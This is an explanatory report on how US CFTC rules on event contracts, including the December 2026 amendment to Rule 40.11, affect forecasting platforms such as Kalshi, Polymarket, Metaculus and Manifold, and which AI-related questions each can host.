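# What CFTC prediction-market policy means for AI forecasting platforms

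## How the CFTC decides which forecasts can be traded for money

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US federal agency that regulates futures, options and swaps, also decides which contracts on future events the American public may trade for money. Its decisions have split AI forecasting platforms into two groups. Kalshi and Polymarket run markets where people trade such contracts for dollars under CFTC rules. Metaculus collects probability estimates and awards points for accuracy, and Manifold runs markets in mana, a site currency that users cannot cash out. The legal difference between the two groups is whether users trade for money, even when users are forecasting the same thing, such as when a company will release its next model.

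### Event contracts and the need for an exchange

An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents today and pays $1 if a certain company releases a new AI model by the end of March. The buyer makes 70 cents if the model is released by then and loses 30 cents if it is not. Whoever takes the other side of the trade puts up the remaining 70 cents and collects the whole dollar if March ends without a release.

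At that price, the buyer breaks even on average if the chance of a release is 30%. A trader who puts the chance at 45% expects to make 15 cents on each contract and has reason to keep buying, which pushes the price up, while a trader who puts it at 20% has reason to sell. A market in such contracts is called a prediction market, and the price where buying and selling balance is a rough estimate of the probability, leaving aside fees and the cost of tying up money.

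US law treats event contracts as derivatives. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) defines a derivative as a contract whose value comes from an underlying asset or variable, such as the wheat in wheat futures. In an event contract, that variable is the outcome of an event. The Commodity Exchange Act, which the CFTC administers, defines "swap" broadly enough to include agreements in which a payment depends on whether an event occurs, as long as the event has a potential "financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Few events that people would want to trade on fall outside this definition.

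The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the June proposal that became the December rule, explains who may trade swaps and where. Since the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, anyone who is not, broadly speaking, an institutional investor may trade them only on a "designated contract market", an exchange licensed by the CFTC. Event contracts written as futures face the same requirement. A company that wants to offer event contracts to the public on its website therefore needs the licence, or some assurance that the agency will not pursue it for lacking one.

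The commission also claims exclusive authority over these exchanges, which several states dispute in lawsuits over sports contracts. In October 2026 it tried to settle the question by regulation. *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition* (Tupikova, 2026) reported two measures, one excluding licensed sportsbooks from the definition of a swap and the other proposing to include event contracts in it. Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority* described the aim as putting sports, politics and culture contracts beyond state authority.

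### No-action letters and self-certification

The CFTC's first approach was the no-action letter, in which staff say they will not recommend enforcement against a named operator that meets stated conditions. Staff issued one in 1992 for the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange for trading on elections and economic indicators that business faculty at the University of Iowa run for teaching and research. They replaced it with a fuller letter in 1993. The conditions limit how many traders can use the market at once and how much each can risk.

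PredictIt, a political market that Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand set up for educational purposes, got a similar letter in 2014. The letter allowed contracts on elections and other political questions, but not on war, terrorism or assassination, and capped each trader's stake.

CFTC staff can try to withdraw a no-action letter after issuing it. In August 2022 they withdrew PredictIt's, saying that the university had not run the market within the letter's terms, and told the site to wind down by February 2023. Traders and academics who used its data sued. In July 2023 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit found that the withdrawal was probably arbitrary because staff had not properly explained it, and the site stayed open. According to the CFTC, an amended letter in July 2025 let the university transfer the market to the Prediction Market Research Consortium, a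 US non-profit. The case gave operators some protection against a sudden reversal, but a no-action letter still can't support a large business, because the caps on stakes that make staff willing to issue one also keep the market small.

Commercial exchanges register with the CFTC, which licensed its first prediction market, HedgeStreet, in 2004. Kalshi also registered, and Polymarket eventually did so after paying a CFTC penalty in 2022 for operating without a licence. A registered exchange must list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation, enforce its own rules and watch trading for signs of abuse.

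In return it gets speed. Until 2000 an exchange needed the commission's approval for each new contract. Now it can self-certify, which means filing a statement that the contract complies with the law and listing it on the next business day. An exchange may still ask for approval in advance, but it has no obligation to. By 2025 more than $25 billion a year was changing hands on registered prediction markets, according to the CFTC, which noted a marked rise in self-certified event contracts. (The futures market as a whole had a notional value of around $31 trillion, so this was still a corner of the agency's work.)

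### The special rule and the first Rule 40.11

Self-certification gives the CFTC little control over a contract before it starts trading. The commission can halt a listing while it pursues a false certification, and it can bring an enforcement case. Congress added another power for a few sensitive subjects in the Dodd-Frank Act. The CFTC calls this provision, section 5c(c)(5)(C) of the Commodity Exchange Act, the special rule.

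Under the special rule, the commission "may determine" that an event contract is contrary to the public interest if it "involves" a listed activity. The list covers activity that is unlawful under federal or state law, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, and any similar activity that the commission adds by regulation. As of June 2026, it had added none. Once the commission makes that finding about a contract, no exchange may list it. Until then, the special rule does not forbid a contract on a war or a football match.

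Under Rule 40.11, which the commission adopted in 2011 to apply this power, an exchange "shall not list" a contract that "involves, relates to, or references" the activities Congress named. The commission thus extended the provision from contracts that involve war, for example, to those that merely refer to it, and omitted the public-interest finding from the prohibition. WilmerHale's *10 Takeaways from the CFTC Event Contracts Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) calls the old text a "blanket determination" and notes that it left the listed activities undefined. The commission agreed in 2011 that "gaming" needed a definition but left it to a later rule, which took fifteen years.

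The CFTC now says it never applied Rule 40.11 as an automatic ban. It cites another paragraph of the rule, which provides a 90-day review for contracts that "may involve" a listed activity; a review would have little purpose if it always ended in prohibition. The agency also says it has made an explicit public interest finding every time it has prohibited a contract. This fairly describes the agency's practice but is a strained reading of "shall not", and exchanges had to plan for both an automatic ban and case-by-case review.

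It was also unclear what would make a contract contrary to the public interest. From 1974 to 2000 the commission applied an "economic purpose" test, asking whether businesses could use a contract to hedge a risk or discover a price. Congress repealed the provision behind that test in 2000. In a short exchange on the Senate floor in 2010, Senator Dianne Feinstein suggested that the special rule should catch contracts whose main use was speculation. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote that rule, said that contracts on the Super Bowl or the Kentucky Derby would serve no real commercial purpose.

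Whether those remarks revived the old test matters a good deal for forecasting. A contract on whether Congress will pass a bill may give the public useful information even if no company uses it as insurance. The commission noticed this as early as 2008, when it called event contracts "information aggregation vehicles" and asked what public interests they served. It received 31 comments and took no further action.

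### The fight over election contracts

The commission has used the special rule to prohibit contracts twice, both times over elections. The first order, in April 2012, prohibited self-certified contracts from the North American Derivatives Exchange (Nadex) on control of the House and Senate and on ten presidential candidates. The commission equated gaming with gambling and reasoned that, because an election is a contest between candidates, taking a position on the result was close enough to betting on a contest. It then revived the economic purpose test, finding that the economic effects of an election were too unpredictable for anyone to hedge with the contracts. It added that trading in them might damage the integrity of the vote.

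Kalshi tried again in June 2023 with contracts on which party would control each chamber of Congress. The commission prohibited them that September on much the same grounds, with a fuller argument about the wording. It read "involve" broadly, so that a contract could involve gaming even if the underlying event was not a game, as long as the contract "considered as a whole" had a connection to gaming. The commission found that connection in the purchase itself, because the buyer staked money on a contest between other people. By the same reasoning, it concluded that the contracts also involved unlawful activity, because many states forbid betting on elections.

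In its order, the CFTC also doubted that the contracts were useful as a hedge. They paid all or nothing and settled only once every two years, while any costs to a business from a change in party control would arise indirectly and in amounts that didn't match the payout. The agency also warned that traders might spread misinformation to move the price.

If buying a contract counts as gaming because the buyer stakes money on an uncertain outcome, nearly every event contract is gaming, and Congress would not have needed to list any other activity. Kalshi sued, and in September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb of the federal district court in Washington ruled for the company and threw out the order. She read "gaming" as playing games, or playing games for stakes, and an election is not a game. She took "involve" to refer to the event underlying the contract, not the act of trading it. That reading fits the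 other listed activities, such as terrorism and war, because buying a contract is not an act of either. She found that the election contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, so she did not decide whether they were contrary to the public interest.

The CFTC appealed, but in October 2024 an appeals court declined to suspend the ruling during the appeal, and Americans traded Kalshi's contracts through that November's elections. The CFTC dropped the appeal in May 2025, after the change of presidential administration (Mayer Brown, 2026). The ruling stands, but no higher court has ruled on what "gaming" means in the special rule, and a district judge's interpretation does not bind other courts.

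While the suit was pending, the commission also sought the same result through regulation. In May 2024 it proposed to treat every contract involving a listed activity as contrary to the public interest, without case-by-case review, and to define gaming to expressly include elections, awards and sports. If the proposal had become final, registered exchanges would have lost whole categories of forecasts at once.

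The CFTC (2026) formally withdrew the 2024 proposal on 4 February 2026 and said that anything further would come as a new proposal. It cited the disputes with the states and unsettled questions about the definition of a swap. In the press release, its chairman, Michael Selig, called the 2024 plan a "frolic into merit regulation", meaning an attempt by officials to judge which products deserve to exist (CFTC, 2026).

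### The rule of 4 December 2026

The replacement took ten months. The commission asked for public comment in March, received about 3,500 letters, published its proposal in June and approved the final rule on 4 December (release 9334-26). According to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026), the release gave only the title and the parts of the regulation affected. The rule amends Rule 40.11 and adds an appendix to the same part of the CFTC's regulations.

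In the June text, the commission set out a three-step inquiry. It first asks whether the product is an event contract covered by the special rule, which excludes contracts on changes in interest rates, exchange rates, securities prices or inflation. It then asks whether the contract involves a listed activity, and only then whether the contract is contrary to the public interest. Gayed (2026), in *The CFTC Just Wrote the Prediction-Market Rulebook*, describes the final rule as a two-step test. The difference is probably in how the steps are counted, since several commenters had already counted two by leaving out the first question.

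The second step has changed most. Gayed reports that a contract now involves an activity only if its payout depends on whether, or to what extent, something happens within that activity. The new wording drops "relates to" and "references." A contract on a country's wheat exports would therefore not involve war, even if everyone trading it was thinking about one, because it would settle on the exports. The commission has in effect adopted Judge Cobb's approach to "involve" after opposing it in court for a year.

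The June proposal also defines gaming, previously undefined, as a rule-based activity that people typically take part in for recreation or to entertain others, with measurable outcomes that depend on luck, skill or athletic ability. This definition covers sports but apparently not elections. Cleary Gottlieb's *The CFTC Proposes Rules in Connection with the Special Rule* likewise treats the proposal as a change in the commission's position on political contracts.

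A contract that does involve a listed activity goes on to the public-interest factors. EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) gives those in the final rule as follows:

- the contract's value for hedging and price discovery;
- weaknesses in how it settles;
- the risk of manipulation or market disruption;
- the possible misuse of confidential information;
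- the strain it would put on the exchange's compliance systems.

The commission weighs the factors together, so a contract that does poorly on one may still be allowed. But it expects to prohibit the overwhelming majority of contracts that settle directly on terrorism, assassination or war.

This may differ from the June proposal, which headed its first factor "Price Discovery and Information Aggregation Utility", with no mention of hedging. EconoTimes names hedging and price discovery in its list and mentions information aggregation only later, among the benefits that a prohibition could remove. That could be a reporter's paraphrase or a real shift in emphasis. In June, the commission stated firmly that the economic purpose test had not returned and that, in its preliminary view, the reasoning of the 2012 Nadex order was incorrect. Under the June approach, an exchange defending a contract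 on its value as a forecast would have a much stronger case than Nadex or Kalshi had.

The timetable is the same in both versions. The 90 days run from the written determination that opens the review.

| Deadline | What happens |
|---|---|
| Within 10 days of listing | The commission opens a review |
| Day 15 | The exchange must have the agency's concerns in writing |
| Day 30 | The exchange may reply and offer changes or safeguards |
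| Day 60 | The Director of Market Oversight, with the General Counsel's agreement, may send the commission a recommendation |
| Day 70 | The exchange may answer the recommendation |
| Day 90 | The commission may issue a final order |

The review can run past 90 days only if the exchange requests or agrees to an extension. Without an extension, the contract stays listed if day 90 passes with no order. This default favours the exchange, especially because trading can continue during the review. The CFTC conceded in June that it may ask an exchange to suspend a contract under review, but that no statute requires the exchange to comply. If the CFTC issues an order, traders' positions are closed out. The June proposal would also let the commission review similar contracts as a group and issue one order for all of them, a sensible precaution when exchanges can list new ones overnight.

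None of this is in force yet. The rule takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, and on 4 December the text still needed technical corrections, so it cannot take effect before February 2027. Until then the 2011 wording applies. Gayed lists two other measures, a final rule of 23 November on data reporting and a 226-page proposal of 3 December that would restrict advertising, undisclosed payments to influencers and the use of credit cards to fund accounts.

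Selig called the December rule a "durable, transparent framework", but he adopted it as the only sitting commissioner. The CFTC has five seats, of which one party may hold no more than three, and the other four have been empty since his appointment in December 2025. The Commodity Exchange Act lets the remaining commissioners exercise the agency's full powers, so the vacancies do not in themselves undermine the rule. However, Selig did not have to persuade any colleagues, and a future majority could rewrite the rule through the same process of proposal and comment.

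The CFTC may gain two more commissioners. Marquez (2026) reported in *CFTC nominations advance to full Senate following committee approval* that the Senate agriculture committee voted unanimously on 30 November to advance the nominations of Nathan Anonick, a Republican, and Matthew Rowland, a Democrat. If the full Senate does not confirm them before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the nominations expire, and the president would have to submit them again.

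## How Metaculus and Manifold run without CFTC registration

An event contract has a price, a payout and an opposing trader. Metaculus has none of these, because its users submit probabilities and later receive scores without buying anything. Manifold has all three, but its users trade in mana instead of dollars.

The usual view is that either change puts a site outside CFTC regulation. In the review *Manifold Markets* (2024), Bayesian Investor, who trades on the site, calls freedom from the CFTC and from gambling laws an important advantage of play money. Manifold similarly said in its *Community FAQ* (2022) that it used play money because gambling laws restrict real-money prediction markets.

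However, the CFTC does not appear to have ruled on either design, so the exemption is a common reading of the law rather than an agency decision. The commission's inaction is some evidence for that reading, since it penalised Polymarket in 2022 for running a real-money market without a licence while Metaculus and Manifold operated openly. It could still act against either platform later.

Metaculus has the easier case because the legal definition of a swap covers agreements in which a payment depends on an event, and a score is not a payment. Manifold has to argue that mana is not money, which is less clear-cut because users can buy mana with dollars and convert it into donations.

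### The peer score

Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* says the platform is not a prediction market, because its forecasters neither buy shares nor stake money. Metaculus combines their probabilities into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. With no money at risk, the scoring has to give forecasters a reason to report what they believe.

The peer score does this by comparing each forecaster with everyone else on the same question. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it as the average difference between the logarithm of one forecaster's probability and the logarithms of the others', multiplied by 100:

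peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln q)

Here p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and q is the probability each of the others gave to it. Suppose three people give probabilities of 80%, 60% and 50% that a company will release a new model by March. If the release happens, the first forecaster scores 100 × (ln 0.8 − the average of ln 0.6 and ln 0.5), or about +38. If it doesn't, the score uses the probabilities they gave to "no", 20%, 40% and 50%, and the first forecaster scores about −80.

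| Forecast | Score if the release happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +37.9 | −80.5 |
| 60% | −5.3 | +23.5 |
| 50% | −32.6 | +57.0 |

Each column adds up to zero, as traders' gains and losses do in a market before fees, but nobody on Metaculus pays for a loss.

Because the score is logarithmic, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call such a rule a proper scoring rule. A forecaster who believes the chance is 80% expects to score about +14 by reporting 80%. Reporting 90% would raise the score for a correct forecast to about +50 but lower the score for a wrong one to about −150, reducing the expected score to about +10.

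Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over a question's scheduled open period and counts zero for any time before their first forecast. Someone who joined halfway through would get half as many points as someone who had held the same forecast from the start. This rewards people for forecasting early, when information is scarce. They could still copy the Community Prediction, which beats most individuals, so Metaculus hides it at first on many tournament questions.

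### Why a prize is not a stake

Some Metaculus tournaments pay cash. The Fall 2026 Metaculus Cup, which runs from 28 August to 1 January, has a $5,000 prize pool, and Metaculus will add $2,500 if the Community Prediction beats a guest forecaster, Kiko Llaneras. Metaculus adds up each entrant's peer scores and divides the pool among entrants with positive totals, in proportion to the squares of those totals, so a total of 200 earns four times as much as 100.

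The organiser or a sponsor provides the prize money. Entrants pay nothing to take part and cannot lose money. In an event contract, by contrast, the loser's stake goes to the winner. In most states, a contest is legally gambling only if it involves a payment to enter as well as a prize, and a free tournament has no such payment.

The wording of the Commodity Exchange Act could be read to make a forecasting prize a swap, because the prize is a payment that depends on future events. No CFTC decision rules out this reading. It would also cover a newspaper's free football-prediction contest, which the commission seems unlikely to want to license.

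A prize also can't hedge a risk the way a contract can. A company that would lose money if a rival released a model early could buy contracts on the release and recover some of the loss. It could not insure itself by entering the Metaculus Cup, because it could not choose the size of the payout and would be competing with every other entrant for a share of $5,000.

### Tournaments for AI bots

The same scoring lets Metaculus test AI systems as forecasters. Developers enter bots that research questions and submit probabilities on their own, competing for $175,000 a year, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval*. The main tournament offers $50,000 every four months, and a smaller one offers $1,000 every two weeks. Bots that trade on Kalshi or Polymarket can lose their owners' money, while developers who enter bots on Metaculus risk only the cost of running them.

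*Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the results of the spring tournament, which drew 173 bots, 111 of them from outside developers. The bots answered 297 scored questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March. Ten "Pro" forecasters, whom Metaculus picks by hand, answered 99 of the same questions, and the organisers hid their forecasts from the bots.

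For the comparison, Metaculus combined the Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another. It chose the bots by their results on questions the Pros had not answered, so that luck on the 99 they had answered could not get a bot onto the team. The bot team scored −1.25 against the Pros, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, so the Pros' lead was too small to rule out chance.

In the four earlier comparisons in Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots trailed the Pros by 9 to 20 points. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means the Pros typically gave the actual outcome about 22% more probability, in relative terms, than the bots did. A 1.25-point gap means about 1% more.

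Individually, the Pros did better than their team result suggests, with nine of the ten beating every bot. But the best of Metaculus's own bots ran on GPT-5.1, an old model by December 2026, so the tournament probably understates what bots can do now. On a separate test, AI models have likely matched superforecasters (people with an exceptional record on such questions), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's July 2026 *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The blogger Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that an AI entry from Preseen had come third in a recent Metaculus Cup, behind two humans.

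### Mana and charity

On Manifold, mana works much like money. New users get 1,000 mana free and can buy more, and a share in the right outcome pays 1 mana. If no other user has left an offer, an automated market maker takes the other side of the trade at a price set by formula, so a question with very few traders can still have a working market.

Users can't withdraw money for themselves, but in May 2022 Manifold began sending charities $1 for every 100 mana that users donated. The company presented this as a middle ground that lets people bet with something they value while the site still respects financial regulations. Manifold's *Reminder you can donate your mana to charity* also quotes an earlier grant proposal in which the company argued that charity markets let people trade legally. These are the company's own descriptions of its legal position.

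The play-money argument is weakest for donations. A user can buy mana with dollars, win more by trading, and direct real dollars to a cause they choose. The user never receives the money, which probably matters most in practice, but the CFTC has not said whether it makes a difference that the payment goes to a third party.

The company also controls what mana is worth. In April 2024 it announced that a dollar would soon equal 1,000 mana instead of 100. Thunberg (2024), in *You probably want to donate any Manifold currency this week*, urged users to donate before 1 May, after which 10,000 mana would be worth $10 to a charity instead of $100.

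### The sweepstakes of 2024 and 2025

That change came as Manifold was preparing to add real prizes. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) that growth and revenue had been unimpressive and that the company wanted to adopt the sweepstakes model that some online casinos already used. In this model, customers buy play-money points and get a second currency as a free bonus. They bet the second currency and can redeem their winnings for cash. To legally remain a sweepstakes, the operator must also give the second currency to people who buy nothing. One casino gave out $5 in tokens for each handwritten postcard it received.

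Manifold called its second currency sweepcash. Users got some for verifying their identity, some for visiting daily, and some as a gift with certain purchases of mana. Chosen questions then had two markets side by side, one in each currency. Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* set out a good many restrictions:

- Only adults living in 46 US states could take part. Delaware, Idaho, Michigan, Washington state and Washington, D.C. were excluded, as were all users abroad.
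- Everyone had to give a legal name, date of birth, phone number and address, and some had to upload proof of residence.
- Residents of New York and Florida could not win and withdraw more than $5,000 from any one market.
- The minimum withdrawal was $25, and users could withdraw only sweepcash that they had won when a market resolved.

The prizes also made Manifold somewhat more cautious about which questions to list, as an exchange would be, although it operated without a CFTC licence. Staff, not the question's author, decided the outcome of a sweepcash market, and they preferred yes-or-no questions with unambiguous criteria, broad appeal and an early end date. Few questions about the long-run effects of AI would fit that description.

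Manifold closed its sweepstakes in March 2025. That month Stephen Grugett, the founder and chief executive, gave investors two reasons. The first was that sweepstakes had been a way around CFTC restrictions on election and sports markets, and with those restrictions falling away, companies such as Kalshi were better placed to offer such markets directly. He was partly anticipating the change, since the CFTC did not drop its appeal over Kalshi's election contracts until May.

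The second reason, which he called more important, was that too few people used the sweepstakes. A second currency made the site confusing, and users associated Manifold with play money. So looser CFTC policy contributed to the closure, but by the founder's account the product was already failing. He added that sign-ups and site use had begun rising again after the change.

Grugett now planned to earn money from businesses instead of traders, through a job board and sponsored forecasting tournaments. He wrote that many active users worked at AI companies and trading firms, and that Manifold would aim to become "the leading platform for AI forecasting and discussion".

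Older guides to cashing out on Manifold are therefore out of date. Osieczanek writes in *Manifold Markets Review*, updated in November 2026, that users can now take mana off the site only by donating it to approved charities. Manifold's current FAQ also says that mana cannot be converted to cash. In its privacy policy of 31 January 2026, Manifold (2026) describes the markets as play money but reserves the right to check the identity of people claiming prizes from "sweepstakes drawings". The policy does not explain how these drawings work, but they sound more like raffles than a return of sweepcash trading.

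Grugett has since returned to real-money markets through a separate company, MNX, which he announced in early 2026. MNX is a blockchain-based exchange for sophisticated traders that advertises contracts on AI benchmarks, the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and the price of renting chips. Traders could use such contracts to hedge an investment in AI, which they can't do with Manifold's mana. In June, DigitalToday reported that MNX was in a private test with institutional partners and planned a full launch that summer.

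### What the platforms give up and gain

Users have less incentive to correct mistakes when no money is at stake. In Astral Codex Ten's *Play Money And Reputation Systems* (2022), Alexander describes Manifold users giving a 9% chance of becoming president to a wrestler who had no political experience and had not said he was running. Correcting the price meant tying up a full starting balance of 1,000 mana for two and a half years to win 35. Nobody did, because the same mana could earn more on questions that would end sooner.

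Long-range AI questions have the same problem, because a trader who is sure a market on AI in 2040 is wrong has to wait until 2040 to collect. Alexander suggested interest-free loans, and Manifold now lends mana against a user's existing positions, with a small free loan each day. However, a market must have more than ten traders to qualify, and many AI questions have only slightly more than that. In a June 2026 listing of one user's questions, Accrue's *Manifold Creator* showed 24 traders on which lab would first reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning benchmark, and 16 on when a US court would first rule that an AI is legally a person.

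With so few traders, one person who is confident but wrong can move the price a long way. Bayesian Investor points out that large real-money markets are better protected, because anyone trying to push a price away from its true value has to keep paying the traders who push it back. This protection is much weaker on Manifold because mana is cheap.

Metaculus avoids the problem of tied-up funds because a forecast on one question uses up nothing that the forecaster needs for another. Under the points system that Alexander described in 2022, people earned points for almost any reasonable answer, so someone who guessed quickly on hundreds of questions could outrank someone who researched a few. Metaculus replaced that system in late 2023, and under the peer score careless guesses usually lose points. The rewards are still modest, since most forecasters work for a place on a leaderboard, a small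 chance of a prize, or the satisfaction of being right.

In exchange, the platforms can host questions on almost anything. On Manifold, any user can write a question, open it for trading at once and decide the outcome personally. Manifold gives the example "Will I enjoy participating in the Metaverse in 2023?" A registered exchange could hardly list that question, because it must avoid contracts that are readily susceptible to manipulation, and the person deciding this one could choose the answer. Even a small operator offering such questions for real money would need a licence or a no-action letter. The economist David Rothschild has asked the commission to create a separate path for small markets.

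The benefit is clearest for questions covered by the special rule. Metaculus asks whether the United States and China will go to war before 2035. A real-money contract on that question would settle directly on war, so the CFTC would probably prohibit it. Metaculus's best-known AI question, on when artificial general intelligence will arrive, doesn't raise this legal problem, but it may stay open for decades. An exchange that depends on trading fees has little reason to wait that long.

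### Whether real money makes forecasts more accurate

In October 2026, researchers published in PNAS the largest test so far of whether forecasts on these platforms are calibrated, meaning that events given a probability of, say, 30% happen about 30% of the time. The study covered about one million resolved contracts and questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, in twelve subject areas and with horizons from hours to years, according to a summary quoted by the economist Alex Tabarrok in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (2026). It found that forecasts were broadly calibrated across the platforms and in many of the subjects.

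They also found consistent over- and underestimation in some "highly consequential areas", but the summary does not name those areas or give separate figures for each platform. *The knowability of the future*, an earlier abstract apparently of the same study, suggested that the future may be "statistically knowable" sooner and more widely than people assume. The published summary is more modest and says that the platforms offer no certainty about individual events.

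This is good evidence that forecasts without money can be calibrated, but it doesn't allow a fair comparison of real money with play money. A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. If 30 out of 100 start-ups will fail, a forecaster who gives each a 30% chance of failing is perfectly calibrated but can't tell anyone which to avoid.

The platforms also host different questions. A question about a football match that ends tonight and one about AI in 2035 are not equally hard, and adjusting for subject and time horizon cannot fully correct for that. The platforms settle questions differently too. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* of January 2026 describes how a staff member decides the outcome on Kalshi, while on Polymarket the holders of a cryptocurrency vote on it. On Manifold, the person who asked the question usually decides. If one site were more accurate than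 another, a difference in currency would be only one possible reason.

A fair test would ask both kinds of platform the same question at the same time, with the same rules for settling it. *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, compared Polymarket with the company's own panel of superforecasters on 25 central-bank decisions and found that the panel did better. The matching of questions is sound, but Good Judgment has an interest in the result, and it compared a real-money market with selected experts rather than a play-money market.

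Metaculus similarly claims that it outperformed real-money markets on the 2022 midterm elections. Forecasters tend to err in the same direction across races on the same night, so an election with dozens of contests is closer to one test of accuracy than to dozens of independent ones.

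## What Kalshi and Polymarket can list about AI

The CFTC registered Kalshi as an exchange in November 2020, before public trading began the next year. Polymarket opened on a blockchain in 2020 without registering, and had offered more than 900 markets by the time the CFTC brought a case. In January 2022, Polymarket paid a $1.4 million penalty and agreed to wind down the markets that broke the law. It then blocked US users and continued operating abroad.

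To return to the US market, Polymarket paid $112 million in July 2025 for QCEX, a small company whose exchange the CFTC had registered earlier that month. In November 2025 the CFTC amended the exchange's registration so that customers could trade through brokers, and Polymarket began readmitting Americans in December. It also kept its international site open, so a contract listed there is not evidence that the CFTC would allow the same contract in the US.

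### Rankings, releases and company milestones

Both companies have listed contracts on which lab will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month, when a named model will come out, and when OpenAI will go public. These questions suit an exchange because they resolve soon and a third party publishes the answer.

The ranking contracts have typically settled on the leaderboard at LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. This gives a clear but narrow result, since a lab could have the best model for programming or mathematics and still not rank first. The contract also has to specify which version of the leaderboard counts, because adjusting the votes for the length and formatting of answers can change who comes first.

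A release contract usually settles based on the company's announcement, and its terms must specify whether a preview for selected customers counts as a release. Kalshi has also listed a contract on when OpenAI will announce that it has achieved artificial general intelligence. The price of that contract reflects forecasts of both the technology and what OpenAI will choose to say about it.

AI is still a sideline for these businesses. Kalshi's customers traded $20.1 billion in November 2026, $11.7 billion (58%) of it on sports, according to figures from the investment bank Macquarie quoted in *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (Sieroty, 2026). The other $8.4 billion was on AI, elections, economic data and everything else. Sports made up 91% of Kalshi's volume at the beginning of 2026, so trading in the other categories has grown very quickly.

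### Two contracts under the December rule

Two hypothetical contracts illustrate how the new Rule 40.11 applies to questions about AI. The CFTC has not ruled on either, and this analysis uses examples from its June proposal, some of which may have changed in the final text.

The first contract pays if Lab X releases model Y by 31 March. It settles on a product launch, which is not a listed activity, so the special rule does not apply and the commission does not consider the public-interest factors. The exchange can self-certify the contract.

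This is slightly odd, because a release date has some of the features that worry the commission most in sports contracts. Sieroty quotes a letter to an appeals court in which Kalshi's lawyer, William Havemann, says the final rule disfavours contracts on refereeing decisions and on "discrete actions involving specific participants". One person can control such an event, and a few others may know about it in advance. The same is true of a model launch, which a chief executive can postpone. But for the AI contract, the exchange has only its general duty to avoid contracts that are easy to manipulate.

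The second contract pays if an AI-assisted cyberattack causes $1 billion in damage before 2028. The attack itself triggers payment, and inside the United States it would almost certainly be a crime, and so a listed activity. Abroad, it could count as terrorism. The CFTC wrote in June that terrorism includes cyberattacks that cause substantial disruption, if they involve coercion or intimidation and have some link to a political or social group or ideology. One of its examples was a politically motivated cyberattack that shuts down electricity transmission in New York for more than a day.

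The commission could therefore review the contract and would probably prohibit it. In its June text, the commission calls it "highly likely" that contracts on federal crimes are contrary to the public interest. A payout might encourage someone to commit the crime, and publicity might encourage copycats. Someone planning an attack could also buy "no" to push the price down and make the attack look unlikely. The commission adds that anyone who learns of a specific plot should tell the authorities instead of trading on it.

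An exchange could argue that insurers and cloud companies would lose money in such an attack and might use the contract to hedge. The June proposal treats a reasonable potential for hedging as a significant point in a contract's favour. The exchange could also argue that a prohibition might move trading to less regulated foreign markets. These arguments seem unlikely to overcome the presumption against contracts on specific crimes. The contract would also be hard to settle, because somebody would have to establish that the attackers used AI and then put a dollar figure on the damage.

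Rewording can help. The table applies the June reasoning to some other contracts that a forecaster might try instead.

| Contract pays if... | It settles on | Likely treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A US court convicts someone of an AI-assisted cyberattack | A court judgment | Outside the special rule |
| Congress passes a law on AI-assisted cyberattacks | A vote | Outside the special rule |
| Total US losses from cybercrime next year exceed a set amount | A national crime statistic | Open to review, but probably allowed |
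| A named hospital chain suffers an AI-assisted attack | A specific crime | Open to review, and probably barred |

The first row follows the commission's example of a contract on whether Bernard Madoff would be convicted of fraud, which the commission said would settle on a lawful act by a court. The third row relies on the commission's exception for general crime rates over long periods. The public could learn something about AI and cybercrime from each of the first three rows, but none would give the probability of a catastrophic attack.

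The rule can apply even if a contract doesn't mention terrorism or war. Suppose a contract pays if AI causes 1,000 deaths in a year, whatever the cause. An industrial accident would count, but so would a terrorist attack or a military strike. Under the June proposal, the commission would treat such a contract as involving terrorism or war unless its terms excluded those causes. The exchange could limit the contract to accidents, but then the price wouldn't reflect the risk of deliberate misuse, which is much of what people worry about.

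Questions about AI catastrophe are harder to list than questions about AI products, but how much harder depends on the kind of catastrophe. The special rule would cover a contract on sabotage of a power grid run by an AI system, but it might well not cover one on an accidental failure of that system. Exchanges also have a commercial reason to avoid catastrophe contracts, because they would pay for legal work on a contract that the commission might close within three months.

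### Trading on a lab's secrets

The people who know most about a model's release date work for the company releasing it. CFTC Rule 180.1 prohibits fraud and manipulation in futures and swaps, including trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Employees owe their employer that duty, so an engineer who learns at work that the launch is on 20 March and buys "yes" on a release-date contract would break the rule. An outsider who spots an unfamiliar model on a public leaderboard and trades on a guess that a launch is near would not be breaking it.

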